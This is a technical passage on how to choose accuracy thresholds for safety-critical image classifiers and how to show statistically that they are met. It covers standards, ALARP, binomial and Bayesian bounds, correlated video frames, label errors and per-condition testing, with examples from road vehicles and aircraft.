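A company replacing a product can require the new model to do at least as well as the old one. The old product has a record in service, and the comparison is simple if both models run on the same images. However, the old product may have been used at lower speeds or with closer human supervision, so its record may not apply to the new one. Small increases in the permitted miss rate can also accumulate. If each version is allowed a miss rate one percentage point higher than the last, a rate of 10% can reach 15% after five versions.

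The best published model is a weaker guide, because the best accuracy achieved so far may not be safe enough. A detector that cut Gauerhof and colleagues' miss rate for distant pedestrians from 47% to 42% would be a real advance in research, but it would still miss far too many people for an automatic brake to rely on.

Teams can also copy a number from guidance. This takes little work, and the assessor will probably recognise the figure. The stop-sign example in Hawkins includes several: the 95% of frames within 80 metres that Paterson and colleagues also use, a maximum position error of 1.2 metres, and a mean average precision of 0.90. Hawkins explains that engineers should start from the number of missed signs that is tolerable per 1,000 miles, but he gives no value for it and doesn't show how to calculate the 95% from it. The developers of SMIRK, the simulated emergency brake, likewise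 took their 93% threshold from an example in guidance.

Copying the 80-metre detection distance is risky because stopping distance depends on speed. A car that starts braking one second after detecting a sign, and slows at a comfortable 3 m/s², can stop within 80 metres from about 69 km/h, but needs 156 metres from 100 km/h. If a team used the 80-metre requirement for a faster car, the car could pass every test and still be unable to stop comfortably at the sign.

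The 0.90 threshold covers three requirements, on missed signs, false signs and position, so a model could reach it by being very good at one and poor at another. Hawkins therefore asks developers to justify the claim that the combined score satisfies all three, but testing each one directly is simpler.

Developers can also ask users what error rates they would accept. Kay, Patel and Kientz developed a survey for this in *How Good Is 85%?* (2015), an early attempt to connect a classifier's score with people's willingness to use it. The survey asks people to judge the acceptability of an application with given error rates, and the paper argues that the relative importance of precision and recall depends on the application. Such surveys are useful for false alarms, because people who find an alert annoying will switch it off. They are much less useful for rare and deadly misses, because few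 people can say from experience whether they would tolerate one miss in 1,000 or one in 10,000, and a pedestrian whom a car fails to detect is not one of the users surveyed. Experts know more about the consequences, but others can't check an expert's figure unless the expert explains how they arrived at it.

### What standards and regulators require

The main rules for cars and aircraft mostly require the developer to choose and justify an accuracy figure for an image classifier, and none of them sets a general one.

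For cars, ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design is not good enough for the situation, such as a camera that cannot see in heavy rain. Developers must set acceptance criteria for the remaining risk and targets for the tests that support them, but they choose the values. ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles, is more detailed about how to do this. According to the summary in Hawkins, developers must:

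- trace each safety requirement for the AI system to a requirement on the vehicle or to a known cause of error;
- justify that the requirements are sufficient;
- give every test of an AI component pass and fail criteria;
- report any conditions in which the system does not meet its requirements.

The 95% and 0.90 figures come from Hawkins's example, and ISO/PAS 8800 does not require them, so a company that writes "meets ISO/PAS 8800" next to either number has not explained where it came from.

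The numerical limits in aviation rules apply to the failure of a function, not to a neural network. Pai's limit of one minor failure per 1,000 flight hours is an example. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), in its 2024 guidance on machine learning, expects the applicant to choose suitable performance measures and show that the model meets its requirements. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for the aviation industry, have been drafting a joint standard (ARP6983/ED-324) that covers how a model is developed but does not prescribe a miss rate.

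The EU AI Act is less specific still, requiring in Article 15 that high-risk systems have an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Providers must state the level and how they measured it in the instructions for use. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. Cars and aircraft largely fall outside Article 15 because the Act leaves their requirements to vehicle and aviation law.

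The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has no single accuracy figure for all image-reading devices either, but it does use accuracy figures when deciding on individual devices. IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, had to exceed 85% sensitivity (recall) and 82.5% specificity (the share of people without the disease it correctly clears) in its main trial. It achieved about 87% and 91%, and the FDA authorised it in 2018. The developer set both thresholds before the trial, so it could not adjust them to fit the results.

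Companies bring many later devices to the US market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to a product already on sale. The earlier product then becomes part of the legal test, with the advantages and weaknesses described above. A sensitivity figure accepted for one device does not transfer to another with a different purpose. At 85% sensitivity, a device misses 15 of every 100 cases, which may be tolerable in screening if patients return for regular checks, but would be much harder to defend in a device that decides who gets emergency treatment.

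### Two kinds of risk acceptance criterion

Any threshold depends on a decision about how much risk is acceptable. Safety engineers have proposed that safety arguments about AI should claim separately that the risk is below a fixed limit and that the developers have made it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

The fixed limit may require the new system to be at least as safe as a comparable existing one, to cause fewer accidents than the people it replaces, or to add very little to the risk of death that everyone already faces. The third requirement can be too strict for current models, and the first can't be used if no comparable system exists. This partly explains the appeal of the human baseline, which is available for any task that people already do.

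ALARP has no fixed number. It requires the developers to keep making improvements until the next one would cost far more than its safety benefit justifies. An invented example for the No Entry sign system, with a limit of 2 missed signs in 10,000, shows how the two claims can come apart:

| Model | Missed signs | What the developers could still do | Below the limit? | ALARP? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
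| A | 3 in 10,000 | Nothing affordable | No | Yes |
| B | 1.5 in 10,000 | Halve the misses with two weeks of labelling | Yes | No |
| C | 0.8 in 10,000 | Nothing affordable | Yes | Yes |

Only model C satisfies both ALARP and the fixed limit. If ALARP were the only test, the developers of model A could argue that their best effort was enough, even though the system is too dangerous to use. Model B already meets the fixed limit, so without ALARP its developers would have no reason to do another two weeks' work that would prevent half of the remaining misses.

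The claims also need different evidence. To show that the risk is below the limit, the assessor needs a test on verification data, with enough images to rule out a lucky result. To show ALARP, the developers need a record of what they tried, how much each measure helped and why they stopped. Both are necessary, because a model that has improved from 20 misses in 10,000 to 3 is still above a limit of 2, and a model that passes the final test may have an obvious weakness that nobody tried to fix.

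It is harder to judge whether risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) for a trained model than for a mechanical part. An engineer can usually estimate how much a thicker steel plate will help, but developers often cannot tell how much another 10,000 foggy images will help until they have trained on them. If accuracy stops improving, the model may have reached its limit, or the team may have run out of ideas. A practical rule is to agree in advance how small the gains must become before work stops, and to have someone outside the team check whether it overlooked an easy improvement.

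The best published model is more useful for judging whether risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) than as a threshold. If a freely available detector misses half as many pedestrians as the company's own and runs on the same computer, the company has to explain why it did not use it. Available models improve, so a fixed threshold that was demanding when the company set it may later be easy to pass. Under ALARP, the company must then reassess what it could reasonably achieve, even if the old threshold still satisfies the safety target.

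## How much test data shows that a threshold is met

Suppose a detector may miss at most 10% of signs, and it misses 27 of 300 in the verification test. The measured miss rate is 9%, which is below the limit. But a detector with a true miss rate of 11% would do at least this well in about 15% of such tests because of which signs the test happened to include. The assessor therefore needs a margin between the measured rate and the limit, and its size depends on how many independent cases the test contains.

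### The exact binomial bound

The binomial distribution, which Pai used to set the per-image requirement, also gives the margin. If a detector misses k of n independent signs, the upper confidence bound on its true miss rate is the value of p that solves

sum, for i from 0 to k, of C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = α

The left side is the probability that a detector with a true miss rate of p would miss k signs or fewer. On the right, α is the risk the assessor will tolerate of passing an inadequate model, which is 5% for 95% confidence. Statisticians call the solution the Clopper–Pearson bound. It is exact in that it uses binomial probabilities rather than a bell-curve approximation.

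Suppose a detector misses 20 of 300 independent signs, or 6.7%, and the limit is 10%. If its true miss rate were 10%, it would miss 20 or fewer in only 2.9% of tests. This is less than 5%, so the detector passes. The corresponding upper bound on its true miss rate is 9.5%. The detector would also pass with 21 misses, but it would fail with 22, a measured rate of only 7.3%.

At 99% confidence, the same 20 misses give a bound of about 10.8%, so the detector fails. The assessor should therefore choose the confidence level before seeing the result. At 95% confidence, a model whose true miss rate is 10% or more has at most a 5% chance of passing. This does not mean that a model that passed has a 95% probability of being good enough.

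Many adequate models also fail a small test. A detector with a true miss rate of 8% meets the limit but would pass the 300-sign test only about 30% of the time. The team would need about 1,800 signs to give it a 90% chance of passing.

### Tests without a single miss

The smallest possible test is one in which the model makes no mistakes. A model with a true miss rate of p gets n independent cases right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For the result to count as evidence at confidence 1 − α, this probability must be no greater than α. Taking logarithms of both sides, and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives the zero-failure rule:

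n ≥ ln(α) / ln(1 − p)

At 95% confidence, a limit of 0.1 requires 29 cases and a limit of 2 in 10,000 requires about 15,000. For small limits, the answer is close to 3 divided by the limit. Each miss raises the number:

| Misses in the test | Cases needed for a limit of 10% | Cases needed for a limit of 2 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 15,000 |
| 1 | 46 | 23,700 |
| 2 | 61 | 31,500 |
| 5 | 103 | 52,600 |

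In the last column, a case is a whole approach to a No Entry sign, because the aircraft system's limit of 2 in 10,000 applies to missed signs, not missed images. At two signs per flight, 15,000 approaches would take 7,500 flights. If a team plans for exactly 15,000 approaches, even a system four times better than the target would have an over 50% chance of missing at least one sign and failing the test.

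Collecting data in stages can save effort. *CORE-RL* (2026), which applies the exact bound to software that learns by trial and error, recommends adding test runs only while certification still looks feasible from the early results. However, the exact bound assumes that the tester fixed the number of cases in advance. Suppose a tester stops at 29 cases if there are no misses, continues to 46 if there is one, and to 61 if there are two. A model with a true miss rate of 10% then has three chances to pass, and does so about 9% of the time instead of 5%. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) avoids this problem with a confidence sequence, a series of wider bounds that stay valid however often the tester checks the results.

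### Why the Hoeffding bound asks for so much more

Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality to calculate how many images the aircraft system's test needs. The test must have at least ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) independent images, where δ is the permitted probability that the measured miss rate differs from the true one by more than ε. He chooses δ = 0.001 and ε = 0.012, half the difference between the required rate of 0.1 and the maximum of 0.124. These values require at least 26,393 images.

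Much of this comes from his choices, and the rest comes from the inequality. Here the changes are made one after another, for a detector with a measured miss rate of 10%:

| Change | Independent images needed |
|---|---|
| Pai's calculation | 26,393 |
| Accept a 5% risk, and only of underestimating the miss rate | about 10,400 |
| Use the exact binomial bound | about 1,900 |
| Allow the full difference between 0.1 and 0.124 | about 550 |

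Hoeffding's inequality holds for the average of any quantity between 0 and 1, whatever its distribution. It must therefore cover the worst case, a miss rate near 50%, where the measured rate varies most by chance. The measured rate varies much less when the miss rate is near 10%, and the binomial bound is tighter because it accounts for this. Pai recognises that his number is pessimistic and suggests an approximation to the binomial as an alternative.

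The gap widens as the limit gets smaller. To show with Hoeffding's inequality that a system misses fewer than 2 signs in 10,000, a tester would need about 37 million approaches without a miss, compared with 15,000 under the zero-failure rule. Engineers who know that each outcome is either a hit or a miss have no reason to collect the extra data.

### Why video frames count for less

All these numbers are for independent cases. A classifier tends to get frames from the same video all right or all wrong, so a team can learn little more from thousands of them than from the first few.

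Survey statisticians have a standard correction for grouped data. If each group has m frames and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two frames in the same group, the variance of the average is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent frames. The first 1 comes from each frame's own variation, and each of the other m − 1 frames in its group adds ρ. Dividing the number of frames by this factor gives the number of independent frames that would be equally informative.

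With 12 frames per approach and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 1 + 11 × 0.5 = 6.5, so 12,000 frames from 1,000 approaches give about as much information as 1,850 independent frames. If the detector misses 9% of the frames, the upper bound on its miss rate is about 10.2%, and it fails a limit of 10%. A tester who treated all 12,000 frames as independent would get a bound of about 9.4% and pass the detector. If the detector either hit every frame or missed every frame in each approach, the correlation would be 1, and the test would give only as much information as 1,000 independent frames.

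The correction has to include every level at which the data are grouped. Suppose the 1,000 approaches come from ten airports, with 100 at each, and outcomes at the same airport have a correlation ρ of only 0.05. The factor is 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95, so the approaches provide about as much information as 170 independent ones. Testers must also estimate ρ from the data, and ten airports are too few for a good estimate. A simpler method is to score each approach as one pass or failure and apply the binomial bound to the approaches. Testers then don't need to know how frames within an approach are correlated, but they must still correct for the correlation between approaches at the same airport.

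Whether a test gives a definite answer can depend on what is counted as one independent case. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, tested car detectors that use lidar, a laser scanner, on KITTI and nuScenes, two public collections of driving recordings. They asked whether a limit on false detections that held in one set of conditions also held in another. They got a definite answer in 168 of 240 comparisons when they counted each frame as an independent case, but in only 5 when they counted each continuous recording as one case.

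Patel and Jung set target limits ranging from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. Even the 1 in 100 limit requires at least 299 independent recordings to choose a cut-off and another 368 to test it. The test requires more because they allow half the error probability there. The nuScenes validation set has 150 recordings, each about 20 seconds long. If a detector made no errors in all 150, the zero-failure rule would put its error rate below about 2%. Counting the same data as 6,019 frames would make the rate appear to be below 0.05%. Patel and Jung add that even the recordings may not be independent, since some come from the same drive, with the same car and weather.

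### The Bayesian alternative

Bayesian methods give the probability that the model meets the limit, which a confidence bound does not. The assessor starts with a prior, a probability distribution for their beliefs about the miss rate before the test, and updates it with each hit or miss.

For a yes/no outcome, the usual prior is a beta distribution, which works like a record of imaginary earlier tests. An assessor who starts with a misses and b hits, and then observes k misses in n cases, estimates the miss rate as (a + k) / (a + b + n). The table shows how three assessors would judge the detector that missed 20 of 300 signs:

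| Prior, as imaginary earlier results | Estimated miss rate | Probability that the true rate is below 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 miss, 1 hit (all rates equally likely) | 7.0% | 97% |
| 2 misses, 98 hits | 5.5% | over 99.9% |
| 15 misses, 85 hits | 8.8% | about 82% |

The third assessor would not accept the model at 95%, although the test results are the same. This assessor's prior may be reasonable if earlier versions of the detector missed about 15% of signs, but the assessor has to show where it comes from.

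With enough data, a weak prior has almost no effect on the estimate. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) estimated a camera model's recall, the share of people it detects, and varied the prior expectation from 10% to 90%. The estimate stayed at 65% with 4,242 people in the data, but moved from 22% to 28% with 22 people. Their prior carried the weight of only two observations, so one with more weight would have moved the 22-person estimate much further.

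How much test data a Bayesian calculation can save depends on the prior. An assessor who considers all miss rates equally likely still needs about 15,000 approaches without a miss to be 95% sure that the miss rate is below 2 in 10,000. Anyone who claims to need far fewer is relying on the prior to make up the difference.

*Conservative Bayesian inference*

Assessors can rarely justify a complete prior distribution. In conservative Bayesian inference, they state only the beliefs they can defend, and the method finds which prior consistent with those beliefs least supports the safety claim. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) develops this method for classifiers in self-driving cars.

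Their formula can be applied to the No Entry signs. Suppose an expert assessor, judging by the quality of the development work, is 90% confident before the test that the system misses at most 1 sign in 10,000, half the limit of 2 in 10,000. The least favourable prior puts that 90% on exactly 1 in 10,000 and the remaining 10% just above the limit. After about 7,500 approaches without a miss, the probability that the system meets the limit reaches 95%. An assessor who starts with 50% confidence needs about 29,400 approaches without a miss, roughly four times as many.

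Under this method, a single failure can greatly increase the amount of testing needed. Salako and Muhammad consider a safety monitor that makes one error after about 900 billion correct decisions. If the assessor knows whether the error was a miss or a false alarm, and can defend a small minimum probability for each, the monitor needs about 10 trillion more correct decisions to restore 95% confidence. A calculation that ignores the type of error gives a target about a thousandth as large, which is dangerously optimistic. If the assessor cannot rule out that a good monitor would never make this type of error, no number of further correct decisions is enough, because the error may prove that the monitor is bad. These targets are illustrative, but they show why test logs should record the type of every error, a step that takes little effort.

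Dependence between tests is also a problem for Bayesian methods. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, find that assuming independent tests can make the results extremely optimistic. Salako and Muhammad let the assessor express doubt about independence, and in their example, confidence first rises with the number of error-free decisions and eventually falls. Confidence can fall because a very long run without errors is consistent not only with a system that rarely fails but also with an unreliable system that has operated only in easy conditions. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes cases in which a record with no failures gives less confidence than one with some.

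*Data from shadow mode*

The data for the update can come from shadow mode, in which the model runs in a vehicle and its outputs are recorded but not used to control anything. A fleet of 100 aircraft that each make four flights a day would pass 15,000 No Entry signs in under three weeks. The images come from real operation, but a fleet that keeps returning to the same airports will collect many similar ones.

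Someone still has to establish the right answer for each image. Salako and Muhammad point out that later sensor data can often provide that answer if the model's decision did not affect what happened next, which is an advantage of shadow mode. For example, a pedestrian whom the model missed at 60 metres may be unmistakable at 20. Once the model controls the brakes, a safe outcome no longer shows whether braking was necessary, and engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise. Even in shadow mode, the log contains no sign of a person whom the model, the other sensors and the driver all missed. The results also come from one version of the model, so after retraining, the team has to argue separately that they still apply.

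### Errors in the labels

A test compares the model's output with labels, and people make mistakes when they label images. If 1 in 1,000 of the objects labelled "No Entry sign" is something else, a perfect detector will appear to miss 1 in 1,000. If a zero-failure test for a limit of 2 in 10,000 uses 15,000 approaches, about 15 would have a wrong label, and a perfect detector would almost certainly fail.

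Re-examining every apparent miss is practical because there are few, but it corrects only the labels that count against the model. Objects that the annotators overlooked are still left out of the measured miss rate. Suppose a test set contains 10,000 pedestrians and the annotators overlook 100 of them, mostly people in the dark or partly hidden. The model misses 1% of the 9,900 labelled pedestrians and half of the 100 unlabelled ones. Its measured miss rate is 1%, but its true miss rate is about 1.5%, and labelling more images in the same way would not reveal the difference.

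Two people can label the same images independently to estimate how many objects both overlooked. If one finds 950 pedestrians, the other finds 940 and they share 900, the estimated total is 950 × 940 / 900, or about 992. They found 990 between them, so about two are missing. This assumes that their errors are independent. If both tend to overlook people in dark clothing, the true total is higher. It is better to identify the objects from a source other than the image, such as a survey of sign positions for airport signs.

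Missing labels also inflate the false-alarm count. On KITTI, Patel and Jung counted any detection that did not match a labelled car as wrong. At one cut-off, 1,536 of these detections lay inside the camera image, barely touched a labelled car or missed it entirely, and overlapped no other labelled object. Some may have been real cars without labels, but Patel and Jung did not measure how many.

A confidence bound doesn't account for doubts about the dataset, such as whether its labels are correct. In *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026), a model for detecting traffic cones finds 2,334 and misses 106. The exact upper bound on its miss rate is about 5.1%, and the paper's calculation assigns less than 0.1% to uncertainty. The paper then adds uncertainty by hand because of doubts about the dataset. How much to add is a judgement, but adding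 none would assume that the labels are perfect. Salako and Muhammad leave label errors out of their model, though they work with failure probabilities near 1 in 10 billion. Showing that a classifier fails so rarely would require labels that are almost as reliable.

### When the test has a different mix from use

The binomial bound applies to the miss rate on images like those in the test. Verification sets often contain extra difficult cases, so to predict the miss rate in service, the tester must weight the miss rate in each condition by that condition's share of real use. A detector that misses 2% of pedestrians in clear weather and 20% in fog misses 11% in a test with equal numbers of each, but only 2.9% in service if 5% of the pedestrians it encounters are in fog.

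The ordinary binomial bound does not apply to this weighted figure. The tester needs an estimate for each condition and must also account for uncertainty about how common each condition is. When Herd and colleagues did this for pedestrian detection, the estimated recall stayed at 65%, but the calculated uncertainty was 21 times larger than when they pooled all the data. The estimate stayed the same because they took the frequency of each condition from the same images they used to measure recall. Their calculation could not have shown whether fog was less common in the images than on the roads, because that requires data from actual operation.

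Patel and Jung show that a model that meets the limit in each of several non-overlapping conditions meets it under any mixture of them, so the mix does not have to be estimated. This requires enough independent data for each condition, and the test images within each condition must resemble those in use. Test images of light mist provide little evidence about performance in dense fog, even if both are labelled "fog". Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues warn in *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning* that test data are likely to share the biases of the training data. If a type of pedestrian is missing from both sets, none of the calculations above will account for it.

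### Targets that testing cannot reach

One of the Swedish car engineers gave one collision in a billion hours as an example of a limit. Under the zero-failure rule, a company would need about 3 billion hours of driving without a collision to show at 95% confidence that its cars met this limit. A fleet of 1,000 cars driving day and night would take over 340 years, and if the software were updated during that time, the earlier hours might no longer count.

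Redundancy is the usual substitute, and it also reduces the amount of testing needed. On the driverless train in the study by Gleirscher and colleagues, a single detection channel would have to handle 2.5 million obstacle encounters without a miss. With two independent channels, each would need about 2,700, and with six, each would need 29.

However, 29 encounters cannot show that the channels fail independently. Directly confirming that all six fail together at most once in 830,000 encounters, as the target requires, would again take 2.5 million encounters. Experiments also give reason to doubt independence. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) found correlated errors in networks that perform the same task, even when they had different architectures and separate training data. Giving the networks different sensor views reduced the correlation more, but not enough to achieve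 the full saving in test data. That experiment used images of handwritten digits, so it does not show how strongly camera and lidar errors are correlated on a road.

Mathematical proof can replace some testing of ordinary software. For a target of one failure in a billion runs, *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* proposes proving the program correct for almost all inputs and sampling the rest. If the unproven inputs account for one run in a million, the program can fail on 1 in 1,000 of them and still meet the target. About 3,000 samples could show that it fails no more often than that. Proving correctness is much harder for a pedestrian detector because nobody has a formal definition of which arrays of pixels show a pedestrian. The method would also need a reliable figure for how often the unproven inputs occur.

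Companies can also limit how much they claim at first. Salako and Muhammad describe a staged release, in which a small fleet operates under restrictions and its record without failures justifies a modest increase in exposure. If an assessor initially considers all failure rates equally likely, then after any large number of independent trips without a failure, the probability of completing 10% more trips without one is about 91%. This claim is much weaker than a claim of one failure in a billion hours, but the data can support it. The company also learns about the remaining risk by exposing people to it, so the restrictions have to keep a failure from becoming an accident while the evidence accumulates.

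## Checking each operating condition, not only the average

A detector can meet its overall threshold and still fail in part of its operating domain. Suppose it must detect at least 95% of pedestrians, and a tenth of the pedestrians in the test appear at night:

| Condition | Pedestrians | Detected | Missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 900 | 873 | 27 | 97% |
| Night | 100 | 77 | 23 | 77% |
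| Together | 1,000 | 950 | 50 | 95% |

Leaving aside the margin for chance, the detector just meets the threshold overall, but it misses almost one pedestrian in four at night. Night accounts for 10% of the pedestrians and 46% of the misses. Performance at night can also get worse without changing the average. If a new version detected 98% of pedestrians by day and only 68% at night, the overall detection rate would still be 95%.

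For this detector, overall recall ranges from 97% to 77%, depending on the share of night driving:

| Share of pedestrians who appear at night | 0% | 10% | 25% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall recall | 97% | 95% | 92% | 87% | 77% |

A delivery company that encounters half its pedestrians after dark should expect a recall of 87%, but it can calculate this in advance only if it has separate recall figures for day and night.

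Accuracy can also differ between groups of pedestrians. In *SOTIF Analysis of Machine Learning Models in Autonomous vehicles*, an undated UL Solutions interview, safety engineer Kaushik Madala points out that 95% accuracy for pedestrians is an average over age, gender and clothing, so accuracy for some groups may be much lower.

### Dividing the domain into conditions

Engineers divide the operating domain by listing the factors that could affect the model, splitting each factor into a few values and treating every combination as a condition. They can easily leave a factor off the list. Madala says engineers tend to assume that nobody crosses a highway on foot, although about 18% of pedestrian deaths in the United States happen on freeways and highways. He also mentions the car's own speed, which may slightly blur camera images at 60 miles per hour.

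By the zero-failure rule, it takes 59 independent pedestrians without a miss to show a recall of at least 95% at 95% confidence. Each condition needs its own 59, so the total grows quickly (the number of values for each factor is invented):

| Factors | Conditions | Pedestrians needed |
|---|---|---|
| Weather (5 values) and light (3) | 15 | 885 |
| Also distance (3) | 45 | 2,655 |
| Also how much of the person is hidden (3) | 135 | 7,965 |
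| Also type of road (4) | 540 | 31,860 |
| Also clothing (3) | 1,620 | 95,580 |

These totals are minimums, because a single miss in a condition raises its requirement from 59 pedestrians to 93. The data are also spread unevenly across conditions. In the test images that Herd and colleagues used for CUBICS, only 22 of 24,650 people appeared in fog at dawn or dusk. At that rate, a team would need images of about 66,000 people to get 59 in this one condition. The team would do better to seek out fog, which doesn't invalidate the test as long as they report each condition separately.

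Testing many conditions also gives an inadequate model more chances to pass one by luck. If a model falls just short of the limit in all 15 conditions and has a 5% chance of wrongly passing each test, the chance that it passes at least one is about 54%. Patel and Jung therefore advise dividing the permitted error probability by the number of results that the safety argument relies on. For 15 conditions, this raises the minimum from 59 to 112 pedestrians per condition. The correction matters if the team intends to permit use only in the conditions where the model passed. If the team would refuse the model after any failure, a 5% error probability per condition is enough, because a model that is inadequate in even one condition has at most a 5% chance of passing there.

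Teams can limit the number of combinations by leaving out irrelevant factors. Madala suggests using separate models for separate tasks, so that a model that only detects pedestrians needs no tests on vehicles. Teams can also test each factor on its own, along with any pairs that engineers suspect will cause errors. This takes far fewer images, but it can miss a combination that nobody suspected. For example, a detector might pass in rain by day and on dry roads at night, but fail on wet roads at night because of reflected headlights.

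The accuracy measured for each condition is still an average, however finely a team divides the domain. In an example from Herd and colleagues, a detector may often miss people in dark clothing at night even if its overall recall at night looks acceptable.

### A separate estimate for each situation

CUBICS keeps a running estimate of recall for each combination of conditions, which Herd and colleagues call a situation. Each estimate starts with the weight of two imaginary cases, normally one detection and one miss, and changes as real results arrive:

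estimated recall = (detections + 1) / (cases + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (cases + 2)

On the road, the software may be unable to identify its situation with certainty. CUBICS then divides each result between the possible situations. If the software estimates an 80% chance of rain, a missed pedestrian adds 0.8 of a miss to the rain record and 0.2 to the dry record.

Dividing results in this way makes situations look more alike than they are. Suppose a detector misses 20% of pedestrians in rain and 2% in dry weather, and encounters equal numbers of pedestrians in each. If the software always assigns the true weather a probability of 80%, the estimated miss rates will approach 16.4% for rain and 5.6% for dry weather as data accumulates, instead of the true rates. Herd and colleagues did not test this part of the method. In their simulation of eight situations over 5,000 operating cycles, the software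 always had the true situation, and the estimates approached the correct failure rates, as expected.

Their main experiment used YOLOv12, a fast general-purpose object detector, which they trained on BDD100K, a public collection of 100,000 labelled driving images. They tested it on 10,000 of these images, which carry labels for the weather and time of day. The results for the "person" class included:

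| Situation | Detected | Missed | Estimated recall | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All people together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.005 |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

The pooled figure suggests a detector that finds about two people in three, with almost no doubt about the number. It gives no sign that the detector found only 5 of 22 people in fog at dawn or dusk. Leaving those 22 people out would raise the pooled recall by just 0.04 percentage points. (A recall of 65% is far too low for an automatic brake in any case, so the experiment demonstrates the method and does not support using this detector.)

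Herd and colleagues suggest improving the model if recall is clearly too low, and testing more if recall looks adequate but the estimate is based on little data. They put the foggy situation in the group that needs more testing, but an estimate of 25% does not look adequate. If the cases are independent, 5 detections in 22 cases give an exact binomial upper bound on recall of 42% at 95% confidence. More images would show how bad the detector is in fog, but the team can already conclude that it fails there.

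The uncertainty figure is also easy to misread, because it depends only on the number of cases. A detector that found all 22 people would have the same uncertainty of 0.083. The test images contained only one truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. CUBICS put recall for that situation at 33%, mostly because of its starting assumption. An assessor should treat the 33% as no evidence either way and still calculate a confidence bound for any situation that matters.

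Wrong weather labels can also distort the results for situations with few people. Herd and colleagues simulated such mistakes by moving results from clear days into other situations, and moving even a few visibly raised the estimate for fog. By their formula, if 1% of the people seen on clear days were labelled "foggy, dawn or dusk", the estimated recall for fog would double from 25% to 51%. They report that uncertainty grows with such mistakes, but their formula gives a decrease for the foggy situation, from 0.083 to 0.03, because the mislabelled people count as extra evidence. Before relying on a result for a rare condition, someone should look at its images, which takes little time when there are only 22 people.

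### Moving a cut-off from one condition to another

A team may want to choose a setting in good conditions and keep it in bad ones. Patel and Jung tested whether this works for a lidar-based car detector. Their detector combines four separately trained networks and calculates two measures of uncertainty for each detection. One rises when the networks disagree about the car's position and size, and the other rises when they are less confident that a car is there. The software rejects any detection whose uncertainty exceeds a cut-off, so the path-planning software never receives it.

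The requirement limits the share of wrong detections among those the software accepts, calculated for each frame and then averaged over all frames. Patel and Jung chose a cut-off on one part of the data from one condition, such as clear weather, and applied it unchanged to separate data from another, such as rain. They then calculated a confidence interval for the share of wrong detections in the new condition. There are three possible outcomes, shown here for a limit of 10% with invented intervals:

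| Outcome | Example interval | What the team should do |
|---|---|---|
| The limit holds | 6% to 9% | Use the cut-off, if the detector also finds enough of the real cars |
| The limit does not hold | 12% to 17% | Choose another cut-off for this condition, or change the system or its permitted use |
| Not determined | 7% to 14% | Collect more data and treat the condition as unverified |

Sometimes the test cannot start, because no cut-off meets the limit even in the condition where the team tries to choose it.

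When Patel and Jung counted each frame as an independent case, cut-offs often broke the 10% limit when applied to a harder condition. Cut-offs chosen for near cars failed on far ones, and cut-offs chosen in clear weather failed in rain, for at least one of the two uncertainty measures in at least four of five random divisions of the data. The limit held every time in the opposite directions, from far to near and from rain to clear weather. At the stricter 1% limit, the data did not show a failure in either direction between clear weather and rain.

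The area under the ROC curve, a common quality score, did not reveal the problem in rain. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong detection has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct one. For one of the uncertainty measures, it was 0.84 in clear weather and 0.86 in rain, so the measure separated wrong detections from correct ones at least as well in rain. But wrong detections made up 42% of all detections in rain, compared with 33% in clear weather. With the cut-off unchanged, the average share of wrong detections among those accepted rose from 9% to 17%.

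*Frames or recordings*

These conclusions no longer held when Patel and Jung counted each recording, instead of each frame, as one independent case. Only five comparisons then gave a definite result, and in all five the 10% limit was met.

The nuScenes data contained 24 recordings of rain in daylight, which was too few because it left only 9 to 12 for each test. Even if the software had accepted no wrong detection in 12 recordings, the test could only have shown that the share of such recordings with an accepted wrong detection was below about 26%.

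The random divisions had also put similar frames from one recording into both the selection data and the test data. To test whether this explained the failures, Patel and Jung ran a third version in which they kept all frames from each recording in the same set but still counted each frame as a case. The failures that had appeared in at least four of the five divisions appeared again. The change in the conclusion therefore came from counting recordings as cases, not from frames leaking between the two sets.

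The results for frames are a good reason to suspect that the detector fails in rain, but they do not prove it, and the results for recordings do not show that it works. The rainy recordings also came from different places with different traffic, so rain may not be the cause of the worse results. The correct entry in a safety case for the detector's performance in rain is "not determined".

*Meeting the limit by rejecting correct detections*

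When Patel and Jung counted frames, some cut-offs set for the 1% limit still met it in another operating condition. But those cut-offs kept at most 29% of the correct detections, and in one case almost none.

The requirement counts a frame with no accepted detections as having no wrong ones. Suppose each of 1,000 frames shows one real car, and the software accepts only five detections, all wrong and in different frames. Averaged over all frames, the share of wrong detections is 5 in 1,000, or 0.5%, which meets the limit, but the path planner receives no detections of real cars.

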